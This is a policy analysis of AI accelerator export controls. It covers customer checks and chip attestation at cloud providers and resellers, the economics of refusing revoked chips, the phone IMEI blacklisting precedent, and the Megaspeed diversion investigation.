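Suppose the Norwegian cloud rents 700 H100s to a company with a parent in Shenzhen. The chips total 11.1 million TPP, just under the threshold. If the customer orders eight more servers, the total rises to 12.1 million, and the system should hold the order until the cloud has a licence.

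A chip check can also push a customer over the threshold. Suppose Nvidia revokes the chips in six of that customer's servers, and the cloud replaces them with B200 servers because it has no spare H100s. The customer still has 700 chips, but their total is now 12.05 million TPP. An engineer handling the revocation would probably not notice the increase, but a combined record could add up the TPP automatically. Attestation makes the total more reliable because the device certificate shows what kind of chip is in the server.

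Nobody outside the provider needs to see the whole record. The provider could identify each customer in the chip record by a random reference number and store the names separately, so that an engineer could warn a tenant about a revoked chip without learning who the tenant is. Nvidia does not need customer information, so providers that use Fleet Intelligence should keep tenants' names out of the tags and zone labels they send to Nvidia. BIS would ask for the link between a customer and a chip when it had a reason to, such as a licence application or an investigation. US export rules generally require companies to keep records for five years, which is a reasonable period here.

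### Privacy and cost

A complete record would show how much computing power each company rents, and where. Rivals could use it to see how quickly a lab is expanding, and thieves could use it to find the most valuable servers. Splitting the record limits the damage from a leak, but if the provider can join the parts, a single breach could still expose them all. Neoclouds that struggle to keep one tenant's metrics from another should fix that before they build a database of every customer's owners and hardware.

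Some providers will object to Nvidia's role because Nvidia also rents out computing power, through DGX Cloud, and could learn about its competitors' business. Leaving customer information out of the data Nvidia receives addresses most of this concern, but Nvidia can still see how busy a competitor's chips are if that competitor runs Fleet Intelligence. An independent auditor could hold the data instead and report only the chips that fail a check, but this would cost more and providers would have to trust the auditor.

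Foreign governments may also dislike providers sending information about local companies to a US agency. A provider can instead keep the record in its own country and answer specific requests, which is slower but gives local courts a chance to object. Requests about companies should be easier to meet than requests about people, though the names of a company's owners are still personal data.

China objects to its companies being treated differently. Asked about the reported 49% cap, the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said that Beijing hoped for a "fair, transparent and non-discriminatory" business environment. The BIS rule treats companies differently according to where they or their parents are based, and no technical design will change that, but a check of a chip's status gives the same result whoever rents it. This may be a reason to keep decisions to refuse chips separate from decisions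 to refuse customers, even if both use the same record.

The cost of KYC depends mostly on how many customers need a careful review. A provider could review only those renting at least a tenth of the threshold, or about 76 H100s, and use automatic identity checks and sanctions screening for the rest. Renting 76 H100s costs about $1.8 million a year. If a review took 50 hours at $100 an hour, it would cost $5,000, or less than 0.3% of the first year's rent. A customer could try to avoid review by opening 11 accounts with 75 chips each, so the provider would also have to look for accounts that share an owner, payment method or login pattern.

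Know-your-customer duties are lighter for small clouds. The neocloud with eight servers has only 64 GPUs. Even if all of them were B200s and a single Chinese company rented them all, the total would be 2.3 million TPP, less than a fifth of the threshold for "significant" computing power. The neocloud can't reach that threshold unless its site is linked to others, though it still has to screen for sanctioned customers. A cloud this size can hardly spare even one server, so the chip status check is more valuable to it than the customer checks.

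## Resellers, marketplaces and hosted hardware

A cloud provider can check only the chips it can access, and many companies that sell accelerator time have no access to the chips. Suppose the holder of the smuggled server, instead of selling it, puts it in a colocation company's building and hires a neocloud to run it. The neocloud sells some of the time to a reseller, which sells it on to a university. These parties differ greatly in how much of the server they can see.

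| Party | Physical access | Can it query the chip? | What it normally knows about the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Yes, or through the landlord's staff | Yes, if it keeps a login | Serial number and purchase papers |
| Colocation landlord | Can cut the power, but the lease may forbid opening the server | Not without the customer's help | Size and power draw |
| Neocloud that runs the server | Sometimes | Yes | Serial number and certificate, but perhaps not the purchase papers |
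| Marketplace | No | Only through software on the owner's machine, or by renting the machine | Model, location and measured speed |
| Reseller | No | Only if it gets a login | Product name, region and price |
| Final user | No | Depends on what it rents | Product name and price, sometimes more |

Even a reseller could look up a revocation if someone gave it a copy of the chip's certificate.

### Who rents from whom

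Cloud providers rent from each other on a very large scale. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta all rent GPUs from neoclouds, as do OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia itself, according to Nanos and colleagues. So a hyperscaler that buys only new hardware could still end up renting diverted chips. If it rents whole servers, it can attest the chips almost as easily as an owner could, but it would have to ask the neocloud for the invoices.

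Under GMI Cloud's *Reseller Agreement*, resellers sell hourly access to GPUs in GMI Cloud's data centres without taking over any machine. SF Compute runs a market in blocks of GPU time. Under its *Terms of Service* (2025), an offer lists the price, start time, duration, number of servers, region and "instance type". A buyer may resell the unused part of a block if SF Compute agrees, so time on one server can be sold several times.

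The customer may not know which cloud supplies the machine. SF Compute's *Supplier Provided* terms refer to the company behind the service only as "SF Compute - Supplier". But their heading is "Applicable DO Terms" and their links lead to DigitalOcean, a cloud company, so DigitalOcean apparently supplies at least some of the capacity.

On a marketplace such as Vast.ai, renters may not know who supplies their hardware. Nanos, Nishball and Patel report in *Vast.ai* that renters can generally see which country a machine is in but not who provides it. Their test machine was in Czechia, and they had to guess its operator from its internet address. The brand on a website can also mislead. CloudRift's *Terms and Conditions* describe rental portals that carry a data centre's brand but run on CloudRift's platform.

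A colocation landlord knows exactly where a tenant's server is. It can also guess the type of server from its power draw, which is up to about 10 kilowatts for an eight-chip H100 server, but it cannot tell whether the server was smuggled. The landlord's main recourse is to end the lease, as one did with a unit of the neocloud Megaspeed.

### What the contracts promise about hardware

Contracts in this market contain many promises about customers and very few about where the chips came from.

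GMI Cloud gives resellers its preferred price only if they register each sale under the end customer's full legal name. Resellers must also keep complete records, which GMI Cloud can audit, and promise that neither they nor their customers are under US sanctions. GMI Cloud provides the service "as is" and makes no promise about where its hardware came from.

SF Compute's terms are similarly one-sided. Customers promise that they are not on US export or sanctions lists, while SF Compute disclaims any warranty of title, which is roughly a promise that the seller has the right to sell. Each customer is also responsible for its own users, including "End Users of other End Users". That wording covers any number of resellers. A promise about chips could work the same way in reverse, with each seller responsible for the suppliers above it.

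Marketplaces require a little more of hardware owners. TensorDock's *Supplier Hosting Agreement* (2024) requires owners to promise that they have the right to offer the service and will give complete and accurate information about it. An owner who hid a revocation might break this promise, but one who had never checked probably would not. MicroDC, a small platform, goes further by requiring hosts to own their hardware or have a legal right to use it, and by making them responsible for the legality of its location. That comes close to a clause on diversion, but it only assigns blame and does not help anyone find a diverted chip.

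Other platforms limit their responsibility for the providers they connect with customers. Runpod requires all hosts to pass know-your-customer checks, according to its *Community Cloud host program* page, though the programme no longer accepts new hosts. But Runpod's terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, describe the company as "only the venue to connect Hosts with consumers" and disclaim responsibility for what hosts do. Nvidia takes a similar position in its *Compute MatchMake System Terms and Conditions*, which cover a service that matches customers with its cloud partners. Nvidia is not a party to the resulting contracts and gives no warranties about the matches, even though it is the company that would know which chips it had revoked.

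Some existing terms would penalize an owner for removing a revoked chip. If a server on TensorDock goes down without warning for an hour or more, the owner owes five times its hourly earnings for every hour of the outage. At $2.74 per GPU-hour, that comes to about $2,600 a day for an eight-chip server. An owner must give a month's notice before withdrawing a server with active customers. The owner also needs TensorDock's written consent to access a service while a customer is using it, which would probably rule out attesting the chips. These terms are sensible protections for tenants, but they need an exception for revoked hardware.

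A tenant that gives up a revoked server may also have trouble getting a refund. SF Compute offers refunds for unexcused downtime, but a revoked server still works, so it has no downtime.

### What a tenant can find out

A tenant can attest a chip only if it can get signed evidence from the chip. According to Intel's documentation, this evidence comes from the GPU's driver, which must run on the same server as the GPU. How much a tenant can verify therefore depends largely on who controls the driver.

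| What the tenant rents | Can it attest the chip? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A whole machine | Yes, if the hardware supports it | The provider may need to change the startup settings |
| A virtual machine with its own GPU | Often, if the provider has enabled attestation | The provider controls the software underneath |
| A container (an isolated workspace on a shared system) | Only if the host makes the driver's attestation functions available | The host runs the driver |
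| Access to a model | No | The tenant sees only the model's output |

Hardware support is currently the biggest obstacle. Akash Network's *Hardware Verification using Trusted Execution* lists what its marketplace would need to attest Nvidia GPUs: an H100 or H200 with confidential-computing mode on, a suitable Intel or AMD processor, and changes to the server's startup settings. A tenant in a virtual machine cannot make those changes. One version of Intel's software also returns an error if any GPU in the machine is unsupported. Many tenants can therefore only read the serial numbers.

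When attestation works, the tenant sees the same revocation status as the provider would, and an identifier by which to recognise the chip if the tenant rents it again. A dishonest provider could still forward the tenant's request to a lawful chip elsewhere. Intel's combined check of the processor and the GPU makes this much harder, because the tenant's protected virtual machine and the GPU exchange keys and set up an encrypted channel. This gives the tenant good evidence that it is using the chip it checked.

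A customer who buys only access to a model cannot do any of this. Neoclouds also offer models through services such as OpenRouter, which can spread one customer's requests across several companies' chips. A provider could publish status results for its fleet, but the customer would have to trust that those chips had produced the answers.

#### Why a tenant might check when the provider does not

A neocloud that refuses to host a revoked server it already owns gives up about $140,000 a year, while a tenant can usually move to an equivalent server for about the same price. Tenants also have a reason to check a server's status, because a diverted server may become unavailable halfway through a project if investigators find it. But the ban on dealing with known export violations covers tenants too, so some of them, like some providers, will prefer not to check.

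Very few tenants would need to check. If a server gets a new tenant every week, and a share *q* of tenants check and report what they find, the chance that someone reports a revoked chip within a year is

1 − (1 − *q*)^52

If one tenant in 20 checks, the chance is 93%. If only one in 200 checks, it is 23%. That is still above the 20% at which refusal pays for a neocloud facing the maximum penalty, provided that reports lead to penalties.

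A smuggler could avoid most of this risk by renting the server to one tenant for the whole year. If one tenant in 20 checks at the start of a rental, the chance of a report is only 5%. The smuggler could also offer only containers in which attestation does not work. Tenants' checks are therefore most useful in short-term marketplaces, where owners cannot choose their customers as carefully.

Contracts should say that tenants may attest the chips they rent. SF Compute's supplier, for example, forbids customers to probe its systems or test them for vulnerabilities without written consent. Attestation is not probing or vulnerability testing in the ordinary sense, but a cautious tenant might still avoid it to prevent a dispute.

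### Passing a status result along

Where the final user cannot check a chip's status, the seller could pass on the result of its own check. The seller would promise to deliver only chips with a status of "good", to keep checking them, and to report any revocation within a day. It would also have to get the same promise from its supplier.

The promise is more credible when it comes with evidence, such as Nvidia's signed OCSP responses, which a reseller can forward but cannot alter. However, a response shows only that a particular certificate was good at a particular time. A dishonest owner could attach responses for eight lawful chips to an offer for eight smuggled ones. To catch this, someone later in the resale chain has to attest the actual chips and compare their certificates with those in the responses.

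Resellers may also object to forwarding certificates. A certificate does not name the chip's owner, but a customer that received the same certificate from two resellers would know that both were selling the same server. The customer might then look for the owner and buy from it directly. An independent auditor could prevent this by inspecting the certificates and giving customers only a signed count of good and revoked chips.

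Akash Network has published a detailed design for auditors of this sort. Approved auditors would examine each provider and assign it one of five trust levels. Their findings would expire after a set time, and an auditor could withdraw them earlier. From the middle level up, a provider would have to post a bond, which it could lose for misrepresenting its resources, and regularly publish a digital fingerprint of its inventory. If it stopped publishing, the network would suspend the auditors' findings about it when matching tenants with machines, so that it could not hide a problem by withholding the fingerprint.

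The Akash design is much better at catching fake chips than smuggled ones. Its main safeguard is a speed test, which checks that a provider claiming eight A100s delivers the performance of eight A100s. A smuggled A100 passes because it is genuine. Location checks would help, but chip attestation is optional at every level. The design lets the network add new provider labels without a major software upgrade, so a "no revoked chips" label looks fairly easy to add.

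#### Spot checks and delisting

A marketplace could also check the machines it lists by renting them anonymously. With 2,000 eight-GPU servers listed, it might pick 100 at random each month, rent each for an hour and attest the chips. At $2.74 per GPU-hour, this would cost about $2,200 a month, or $26,000 a year, plus staff time. Any given revoked server would have a 5% chance of being picked each month and a 46% chance of being picked at least once in a year. The marketplace could find more revoked servers for the same money by concentrating on new owners and unusually cheap servers.

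The marketplace then needs the right to delist any revoked chips it finds. TensorDock can immediately close an owner's account and seize its earnings for a serious breach of contract, and SF Compute can suspend access if the law requires it. But a revoked chip may not count as a breach. The simplest solution is for the contract to say that it does, with a lighter response for owners who report the revocation themselves.

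### Three sellers, one of which does not check

Suppose a neocloud in Norway bought the smuggled server in good faith and runs it alongside 19 lawful ones. The neocloud leases all 20 to a wholesaler. The wholesaler leases five, including the smuggled one, to a reseller, which rents the smuggled one to a university. Nvidia revokes that server's eight chips at noon on Monday.

The neocloud checks daily and accepts stored answers, so it discovers the revocation by noon on Wednesday. If each of the three sellers then takes up to a day to pass on the news, the university hears by noon on Saturday.

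Now suppose the wholesaler does not check or track chips. The neocloud's notice identifies the revoked server by serial number, but the wholesaler's records list only "20 servers, H100, Norway". The wholesaler does not know which customer has the server, so it files the notice and does nothing. When the careful reseller asks for proof that its chips are good, the wholesaler sends the OCSP responses from the start of the lease. They are genuine and all show the status "good", but they are months old. Unless the reseller checks the dates, it will reassure the university.

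| Seller that does nothing | Who learns of the revocation | What goes missing |
|---|---|---|
| Neocloud | Nobody, unless someone further along queries the chip's status | The revocation itself |
| Wholesaler | The neocloud | Which reseller has the server |
| Reseller | The neocloud and the wholesaler | Which customer has the server |

The wholesaler's failure is only an inconvenience, because the neocloud can still take the server out of service. The university then loses its machine without warning, and perhaps some work too. If the neocloud fails to check, the revoked server may remain rented out indefinitely.

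The neocloud could give each server a random reference number and publish the server's current status on a web page under that number. The wholesaler and the reseller would only have to copy the number into their contracts once, and the university could then look up the status itself instead of relying on a careless wholesaler. The page would not need to name any customer.

### Who should have to check

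The company that runs the server, which is the neocloud in the Norwegian example, can check it at the least cost. If an engineer spends eight hours setting up automatic checks, at $100 an hour, the cost is $40 for each of the 20 servers. If tenants had to check instead, and each server had a new tenant every week who spent half an hour checking at the same rate, the cost would be $2,600 a year per server. The operator can also act on the result, while a reseller can only complain to its supplier.

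The operator may be the smuggler, so someone with different interests has to check it. The best candidate is usually the first company to take capacity from the operator, such as a wholesaler or marketplace. That company can refuse to do business with the operator and can demand signed results before paying.

Marketplaces will probably reply that they are only venues, and that owners will move to a rival that asks fewer questions. The second objection is fair, and is a reason to apply the duty to all marketplaces at once. Large marketplaces would have a weaker case for objecting to the cost. TensorDock's contract gives its fee as both "twenty percent" and 25%, so it would receive about $33,000 or $41,000 a year from a server that earns $163,000. Either amount would cover the $26,000 rental cost of the spot checks described above. Small marketplaces could share an auditor.

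Landlords have a better case for a light duty, since they cannot query the chips. But when an owner uses a smuggled server for its own work, no reseller or marketplace checks the server, and the landlord may be the only outsider involved. In that case, it seems reasonable for the landlord to ask in the lease for signed status results, especially from a new customer with a room full of accelerators and no clear account of where it bought them.

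Operators may argue that Nvidia should do the work, since it issues the certificates and has the most power over its customers. *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that Nvidia wants to know each neocloud's customers and their capacity needs before it allocates chips. Nvidia declined to comment. Such a list would presumably show the wholesaler in the Norwegian example but not the university. Customers can reasonably expect Nvidia to publish revocations promptly and answer questions about them, but the company cannot check machines that an operator bought through brokers without Nvidia's knowledge.

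## What happened when mobile networks refused blacklisted phones

The closest precedent for clouds refusing revoked chips is mobile networks refusing stolen phones, which they have done for more than 20 years. Networks that took part could block phones quickly. But thieves changed the phones' identity numbers or sent them to countries where networks did not check for blacklisted phones, and there is no good evidence that network blocking reduced theft.

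### How a network recognises a stolen phone

Every handset has a 15-digit number called the International Mobile Equipment Identity (IMEI). The GSMA, the mobile operators' trade association, issues the first eight digits to the manufacturer. When someone switches a phone on, it sends the network its SIM card details, which identify the customer to bill, and its IMEI, which identifies the handset. The network looks up the IMEI in its Equipment Identity Register, a database of handsets, and refuses to connect the phone if it is blacklisted. A thief can't get around this by changing the SIM card, because the IMEI belongs to the handset.

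A thief could still switch to another network, so operators share their blacklists. The criminologist Graham Farrell describes how this works in *Preventing phone theft and robbery* (2015). An operator that receives a theft report adds the phone's IMEI to its own blacklist and sends it to the GSMA's database. The GSMA merges the blacklists every day, and operators download the result. If an owner reports a theft on Monday, every participating network should refuse the phone on Tuesday.

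Under the GSMA's *SG.18 Device Registry Specification and Access Policy* (2026), operators use the list to help decide which phones to block on their own networks, and the GSMA blocks none itself. Some phones are listed for other reasons, such as faults, so an operator may need to know why a phone is on the list, just as a cloud provider needs to know why a chip was revoked.

An early British case looks much like the proposal for chips. In February 2002, thieves stole 26,000 Samsung phones worth about £4.2 million. Samsung knew which phones were missing and passed on their IMEIs, and the phones could not connect, according to The Register's *Call for tougher action, in Samsung stolen phone wake* (2002). Only two British networks could block phones this way then.

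### Whether theft fell

In 2006 all the British networks signed a charter that set a target of blocking 80% of stolen phones within 48 hours. *Study Shows Mobile Phone Barring Works* (axxxr, 2007) reports that all five major networks beat the target in a test the next year. It calls the test independent, but Farrell describes what appears to be the same exercise as the industry's own evaluation and would have preferred an independent one with a transparent method. The test measured how fast the networks blocked phones, not whether thieves stole fewer of them.

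No independent study appears to have compared phone theft before and after blocking. The available figures are crude, but none of them suggests a large effect:

- In Britain, theft and robbery fell less than many other crimes in the years after blocking began. Research that Farrell cites attributes this partly to the spread of valuable goods that people carry with them, especially phones.
- In the United States, which adopted blacklisting in 2013, 3.1 million people reported a stolen smartphone that year, up from 1.6 million in 2012. Smartphone ownership was also growing, though probably not that fast.
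- Among operators that share data through the GSMA's list, reported theft has stayed at about 1% of subscribers a year, according to GSMA's *Mobile Device Theft* (2025).

Blocking may still have prevented some thefts. Phones became much more valuable over the same period, and thefts might have risen further without blocking.

The results were weak partly because thieves could change a phone's IMEI. Technical standards required manufacturers to protect it, but early phones had no good way to do so, and authorised repairers sometimes needed to reprogram it. Hackers sold reprogramming tools at market stalls. Britain banned reprogramming in 2002, but a 2008 study cited by Farrell estimated that 5–8% of the phones in use there had a changed IMEI. A reprogrammed phone usually has the same IMEI as a lawful one, so a network can look for duplicates. Vodafone Ireland did this and blocked the phones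 it found.

### Where the phones went

The other reason is that most of the world's networks did not take part. In 2012 all the networks in eight countries shared their blacklists daily, as did some networks in another 16. By 2019 more than 120 operators in about 40 countries were participating, according to a GSMA presentation by Li. The American trade association CTIA now counts over 170 contributors in more than 45 countries, but that total includes some insurers and other companies. An operator can also contribute to the shared list without blocking every phone on it.

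ITU (2018), the United Nations agency for telecommunications, reported that cost kept many operators from taking part. National rules can overcome this obstacle. Cullen International's *Latin American countries promote user registration and measures against handset theft* (2021) found that every country it surveyed in the Americas had a national blacklist. Brazil, Chile, Colombia, Ecuador and Peru also had whitelists, which let only registered phones connect.

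The best evidence on where stolen phones go comes from London. In June 2025 Darren Scates, the Metropolitan Police's chief digital officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that people had reported about 80,000 phones stolen there in 2024, up from 64,000 in 2023. The police had given Apple and Google a sample of about 4,000 IMEIs and asked where the phones had reconnected. According to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2025), about 75% had gone abroad, with roughly 28% in Algeria and 28% in China and Hong Kong. Scates did not explain how the police had chosen the sample.

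Scates said that blocking worked fairly well in Britain, but that the GSMA's scheme covered only about 10% of the world's operators and was weak in Africa, the Middle East and most of the Far East. That probably explained why most of the phones went abroad. A phone that cost £1,000–1,300 new fetched £300–400 on the street in London, even though British networks would refuse it. Buyers further along the chain paid much more, with some stolen phones selling for up to $5,000 in China, according to the Metropolitan Police's *Met dismantles suspected smuggling gang in UK's largest phone theft crackdown*.

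### Asking Apple and Google to refuse stolen phones

Since October 2023 the police had been asking Apple and Google to close this gap by blocking the IMEIs of stolen phones from their online services. Smartphones need those services in every country, so a blocked phone would lose much of its value even where no network checked IMEIs.

Apple's representative, Gary Davis, worried that criminals would pose as owners to get other people's phones blocked. He said more than 1,000 people a month already impersonated customers to obtain their data or delete their accounts. The police had raised this concern with Vodafone, which said it saw no significant abuse of network blocking and could reverse any mistake. Vodafone's experience is reassuring, but a block by Apple would apply worldwide, which might make it more attractive to blackmailers.

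Google's Simon Wingrove argued that Google identifies users by their accounts, that operators had built the GSMA's list for their own use, and that using it for another purpose would need agreement across the industry. Martin Wrigley, an MP who had once written a blocking system for the network Orange, replied that Google could use both account and device identifiers. The two are compatible. iPhones already send their IMEI to Apple during activation, so at least for Apple, the main obstacle does not seem to have been technical.

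Another MP, Kit Malthouse, suggested a commercial motive, since victims in London spend about £50 million a year replacing stolen phones. Davis denied that Apple benefits from theft. Later that month, Apple's *Written Evidence* (2025) stated that the company was "now considering" how it could block stolen IMEIs.

In March 2026 Mark Rowley, the head of the Metropolitan Police, said the force would ask for a law unless the industry made stolen phones unusable anywhere in the world by June (Metropolitan Police's *Met warns tech firms to act now on phone theft*). In June the police and Apple announced that they were sharing the identifiers of stolen phones and that Apple had changed its security worldwide.

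The change does not appear to be the block the police had requested. The one definite difference TechRadar's *This is going to make a massive difference* found was that Apple had turned on Stolen Device Protection by default. This feature delays password changes when a phone is away from familiar places. 9to5Mac also reports that Apple blocked illicit software that thieves had used to reset phones and sell them as new. Both measures strengthen locks in the phone and don't depend on a mobile network.

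### Telling network blocking apart from locks

Apple introduced its main anti-theft lock, Activation Lock, in 2013. It ties a phone to the owner's account, so a new user cannot set the phone up without the owner's password. Android phones have a similar lock. Both work in any country, whether or not the local networks block blacklisted phones.

British networks had therefore been blocking phones for at least seven years before Activation Lock arrived, and phone theft remained a serious problem throughout. This is the clearest evidence that network blocking was not enough by itself. The United States adopted both measures in the same year, so its later figures do not separate their effects.

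Locks are more likely than blacklists to have reduced theft, but the evidence is thin. Dion Price, whose company Trustonic sells phone-locking services, told the committee that theft fell by about half after California required manufacturers to turn locks on by default, but that the effect then faded. Price gave no data and was promoting a rival system. Locks also failed to protect many phones stolen in London. About 80% of these were iPhones, and 91% of British iPhone users had Activation Lock on, yet large numbers of stolen phones were working again abroad.

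The fall in London's phone thefts since then is also hard to attribute to Apple. Offences fell by 12% in 2025, before Apple's change, and by 19% in the first eight months of 2026 compared with a year earlier (Metropolitan Police, *Met seizes hundreds of stolen phones as thefts hit four-year low*, 2026). The police were running their largest crackdown at the same time. London had 6,700 fewer thefts in the first five months of 2026, and 4,500 of that reduction came from Westminster, where the police had focused (Metropolitan Police, *Met and Apple join forces to disrupt global criminal networks*). A better lock should have reduced theft more evenly across the city, so policing probably explains most of the fall.

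Rowley said that the vast majority of phones stolen in the weeks before the June announcement had not been reset. The police had found that gangs could reactivate phones abroad within days, so this is an encouraging sign for the lock, though the data cover only a few weeks.

### Phones and accelerators compared

| | Smartphones | AI accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Number in use | 6.8 billion | Millions |
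| Value of each | £1,000–1,300 new, or £300–400 stolen in London | About $37,500 as part of an eight-chip server |
| Strength of identity | A number that thieves can change on some models | On recent chips, a secret key that signs a fresh reply |
| Need for an outside network | High, for calls, mobile data and apps | None, if the owner uses the chip in its own data centre |
| Gatekeepers | Hundreds of mobile operators, plus Apple and Google | Nvidia as the main issuer, a few hyperscalers, more than 100 neoclouds, and many landlords |
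| Who notices the loss | The victim, often at once | An auditor or investigator, often months later |

Reprogramming IMEIs did great damage to phone blocking. Faking the identity of an accelerator would be much harder if its chip can attest. The phone industry is now moving toward attestation too. Apkudo's *GSMA Device Attestation Pilot Program* describes a trial in which manufacturers would prove to regulators that an IMEI is authentic and belongs to a particular handset. Older accelerators that a buyer can identify only by serial number could be open to the same tampering as IMEIs.

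AI chips are also easier to police than phones because there are fewer of them and each is worth more. An hour of an engineer's time at $100 is less than 0.3% of the price of a $37,500 chip. A cloud provider can therefore afford to investigate a doubtful chip, while a phone network could never do this for every handset.

Refusal could also hurt a smuggler more than a phone thief, because the smuggler has to buy the goods. If the price of a stolen phone falls by a quarter, from £400 to £300, the thief still makes £300. Katarina Zotovic, a digital forensics analyst, told the committee that gangs might respond to lower prices by stealing more. But a smuggler who pays $300,000 for a server, expecting to resell it for $360,000, loses $30,000 if the resale price falls by a quarter, and has no reason to buy another.

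Phones and accelerators differ most in their need for an outside network. A phone that no network will accept can't make ordinary calls, and without Apple's or Google's services it loses most of its other uses. An accelerator in a Chinese company's own data centre needs nothing from a cloud provider, so refusal would not affect how it works or what the company would pay for it. Refusal would mainly affect holders who want to sell the chip to a cloud provider or rent it out.

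Phone blocking also relies on victims to report thefts, but the owner of a diverted chip may be the smuggler. A shared list of revoked chips would therefore fill up much more slowly unless auditors identified the chips. A whitelist like those in Latin America would avoid this problem, because a cloud provider would accept only chips that the issuer had recorded as permitted in that country. The whitelist could catch smuggled chips that nobody had reported, but it would also exclude lawful ones with missing paperwork.

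The lesson that applies most directly to AI chips is that blacklisted devices can move to places where the blacklist isn't enforced. British networks refused blacklisted phones, and the phones went to Algeria and China. Diverted chips could likewise move to cloud providers that don't check for them. Price said that when one phone company adopted his locks, theft moved to its competitors within six to nine months, until they adopted the locks too. He was selling the locks, but his account fits what happened in London.

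Chipmakers may also be slow to help. Apple took more than two and a half years to reach an agreement with the police, who first had to threaten legislation. Nvidia's motives are similarly mixed, since it has already been paid for the chips that smugglers divert.

When a block is hard to defeat technically, criminals target the people who can lift it. The Metropolitan Police now report that thieves pose as trusted organisations, or threaten victims, to get the passwords that unlock phones. If an issuer can clear a revoked chip after an appeal, smugglers will try to get chips cleared with forged invoices and bribes. Two staff members should therefore approve each clearance, and the issuer should record who they were.

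Someone should measure the effect of refusing revoked chips from the start, which nobody did properly for phones. Farrell suggested that researchers offer blacklisted phones to recycling companies to see which would buy them. With the authorities' permission, researchers could likewise offer a revoked server to clouds and marketplaces. The Metropolitan Police want phone companies to publish how many stolen phones reconnect. Similarly, Nvidia could publish how many revoked chips later appear in status checks, and in which countries.

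## Neoclouds in weakly regulated jurisdictions

A revoked accelerator can go to a neocloud that doesn't check for revocation, in a country that doesn't require it to, much as stolen phones left London for countries where networks would still connect them. Southeast Asia matters most at the moment, because Chinese companies rent a lot of capacity there and US investigators suspect that some of the region's chips went on to China.

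### What refusal costs the holder of a revoked server

At the prices used earlier, an eight-chip H100 server rents for about $163,000 a year. Ignoring the cloud's share, the holder of a smuggled server could earn that much by having a cloud run it. Once Nvidia revokes the chips, clouds that check will refuse the server. Clouds that don't check will still take it, but they can pay less because the holder has fewer options. If they pay a fifth less, the holder gets about $130,000 a year, a loss of $33,000, while the server does as much computing as before.

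That result assumes the non-checking clouds have customers for every revoked server. If they don't, some revoked servers earn nothing.

| Share of revoked servers that non-checking clouds can rent out | Average yearly rent per revoked server | Average loss from revocation |
|---|---|---|
| All | $130,000 | 20% |
| Half | $65,000 | 60% |
| A quarter | $33,000 | 80% |
| A tenth | $13,000 | 92% |

The table assumes a discount of a fifth in every row, which probably understates the losses in the lower rows. Holders with idle servers would accept any rent above the running cost of about $23,000 a year per server, so they would undercut each other. If the clouds that don't check had room for only 900 of 1,000 revoked servers, the rent could in theory fall most of the way to $23,000, a loss of 86%. In practice, long contracts and the secrecy of the trade would slow the fall.

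The first clouds to check for revoked chips achieve very little, because the chips go to clouds that don't check. Most of the effect comes later, when the remaining clouds run short of customers. That may take a long time, because a few clouds can absorb a lot of chips. A single 18-megawatt site could power around 1,800 H100 servers at 10 kilowatts each, or 14,400 chips.

Chinese demand also limits how far the price can fall, because buyers in China pay a premium for chips they cannot lawfully import. A holder whose server is worth too little elsewhere will try to sell it to them if the price covers the cost and risk of getting it there.

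Even a small discount can deter new smuggling, though, because smugglers have to buy their servers. Partial refusal can therefore make some smuggling unprofitable while having almost no effect on chips already smuggled.

### Megaspeed

Alice Huang founded Megaspeed, a Singapore neocloud, in 2023. Nvidia approved it within four days of its creation, and it became Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia, according to *Nvidia’s Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by Free Malaysia Today. A company that new has no accounts and no record with earlier suppliers, so a know-your-customer check could have established little beyond who owned it.

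Megaspeed grew very quickly. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) mentions reports of $12 billion in deals with Nvidia. A photograph in *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) shows the company's large data centre under construction in Kota Tinggi, southern Malaysia, in October 2026.

US authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China, but no court appears to have found that it did. Malaysia's prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, said on 13 November that there was no indication that Megaspeed had moved Nvidia chips out of Malaysia. The company announced an audit to account for all its restricted GPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes*. The audit will be much more persuasive if outsiders can attest the chips and compare them with Nvidia's sales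 records.

#### The rack in Shanghai

The strongest physical evidence comes from Chinese loan documents. The Business Times' *Nvidia Blackwell chips turn up at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026) carries Bloomberg's report that two Chinese companies had installed Blackwell hardware in a Shanghai data centre tied to Huang and Megaspeed. One of them, Shanghai Shuoyao, pledged a GB300 NVL72 rack to secure a loan of 96 million yuan, about $14 million. Nvidia's chief executive once claimed that such systems, which hold 72 Blackwell chips and can weigh more than 1,500 kilograms, were too big to smuggle.

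Bloomberg's reporters found the rack's serial number in the filings and looked it up in a public warranty database, which showed that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had built the rack. Gigabyte declined to say who first bought it, according to *Nvidia Blackwell chips pledged for $14M loan at Huang-linked site* (Stan, 2026). The second company, Shanghai Kezhan, listed a server with GB200 chips and 32 servers with H200s at the same site when it borrowed 90 million yuan in late 2025.

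Exporters have always needed a US licence to ship Blackwell chips to China. But Bloomberg could not establish how the rack got there, and its report does not show that Megaspeed supplied it. Shuoyao describes its ties with Megaspeed as "limited to ordinary commercial cooperation".

The serial number is the most useful detail for revocation. If Gigabyte recorded which chips it put in the rack, Nvidia could identify all 72 certificates without sending anyone to Shanghai. Blackwell chips can also attest, so a cloud outside China that was offered one of these chips could recognise it even if the seller had removed the labels.

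#### The lease in Malaysia

In November the US Commerce Department added Megaspeed and its affiliates to the Entity List. One affiliate, Megaspeed's Malaysian unit Speedmatrix, leased 18 megawatts from DayOne, a data-centre landlord based in Singapore. DayOne began telling its lenders on 24 November that it was ending the arrangement, according to Bloomberg's unnamed sources (*Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy*, Malaysiakini, 2026; Bloomberg's story republished as *DayOne cuts ties with Malaysian Megaspeed unit following US chip curbs*, Free Malaysia Today, 2026). Reuters could not immediately verify the account (*DayOne cuts ties with MegaSpeed after US chip curbs, Bloomberg News reports*, Coglianese, 2026).

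This is the closest known case to a provider refusing hardware over diversion, but DayOne was reacting to the blacklisting of a tenant, not to the status of any chip. It also had unusually strong reasons to act because it had lenders to reassure and was considering a stock-market listing in the United States. A landlord with local lenders and no such plans might have kept the tenant.

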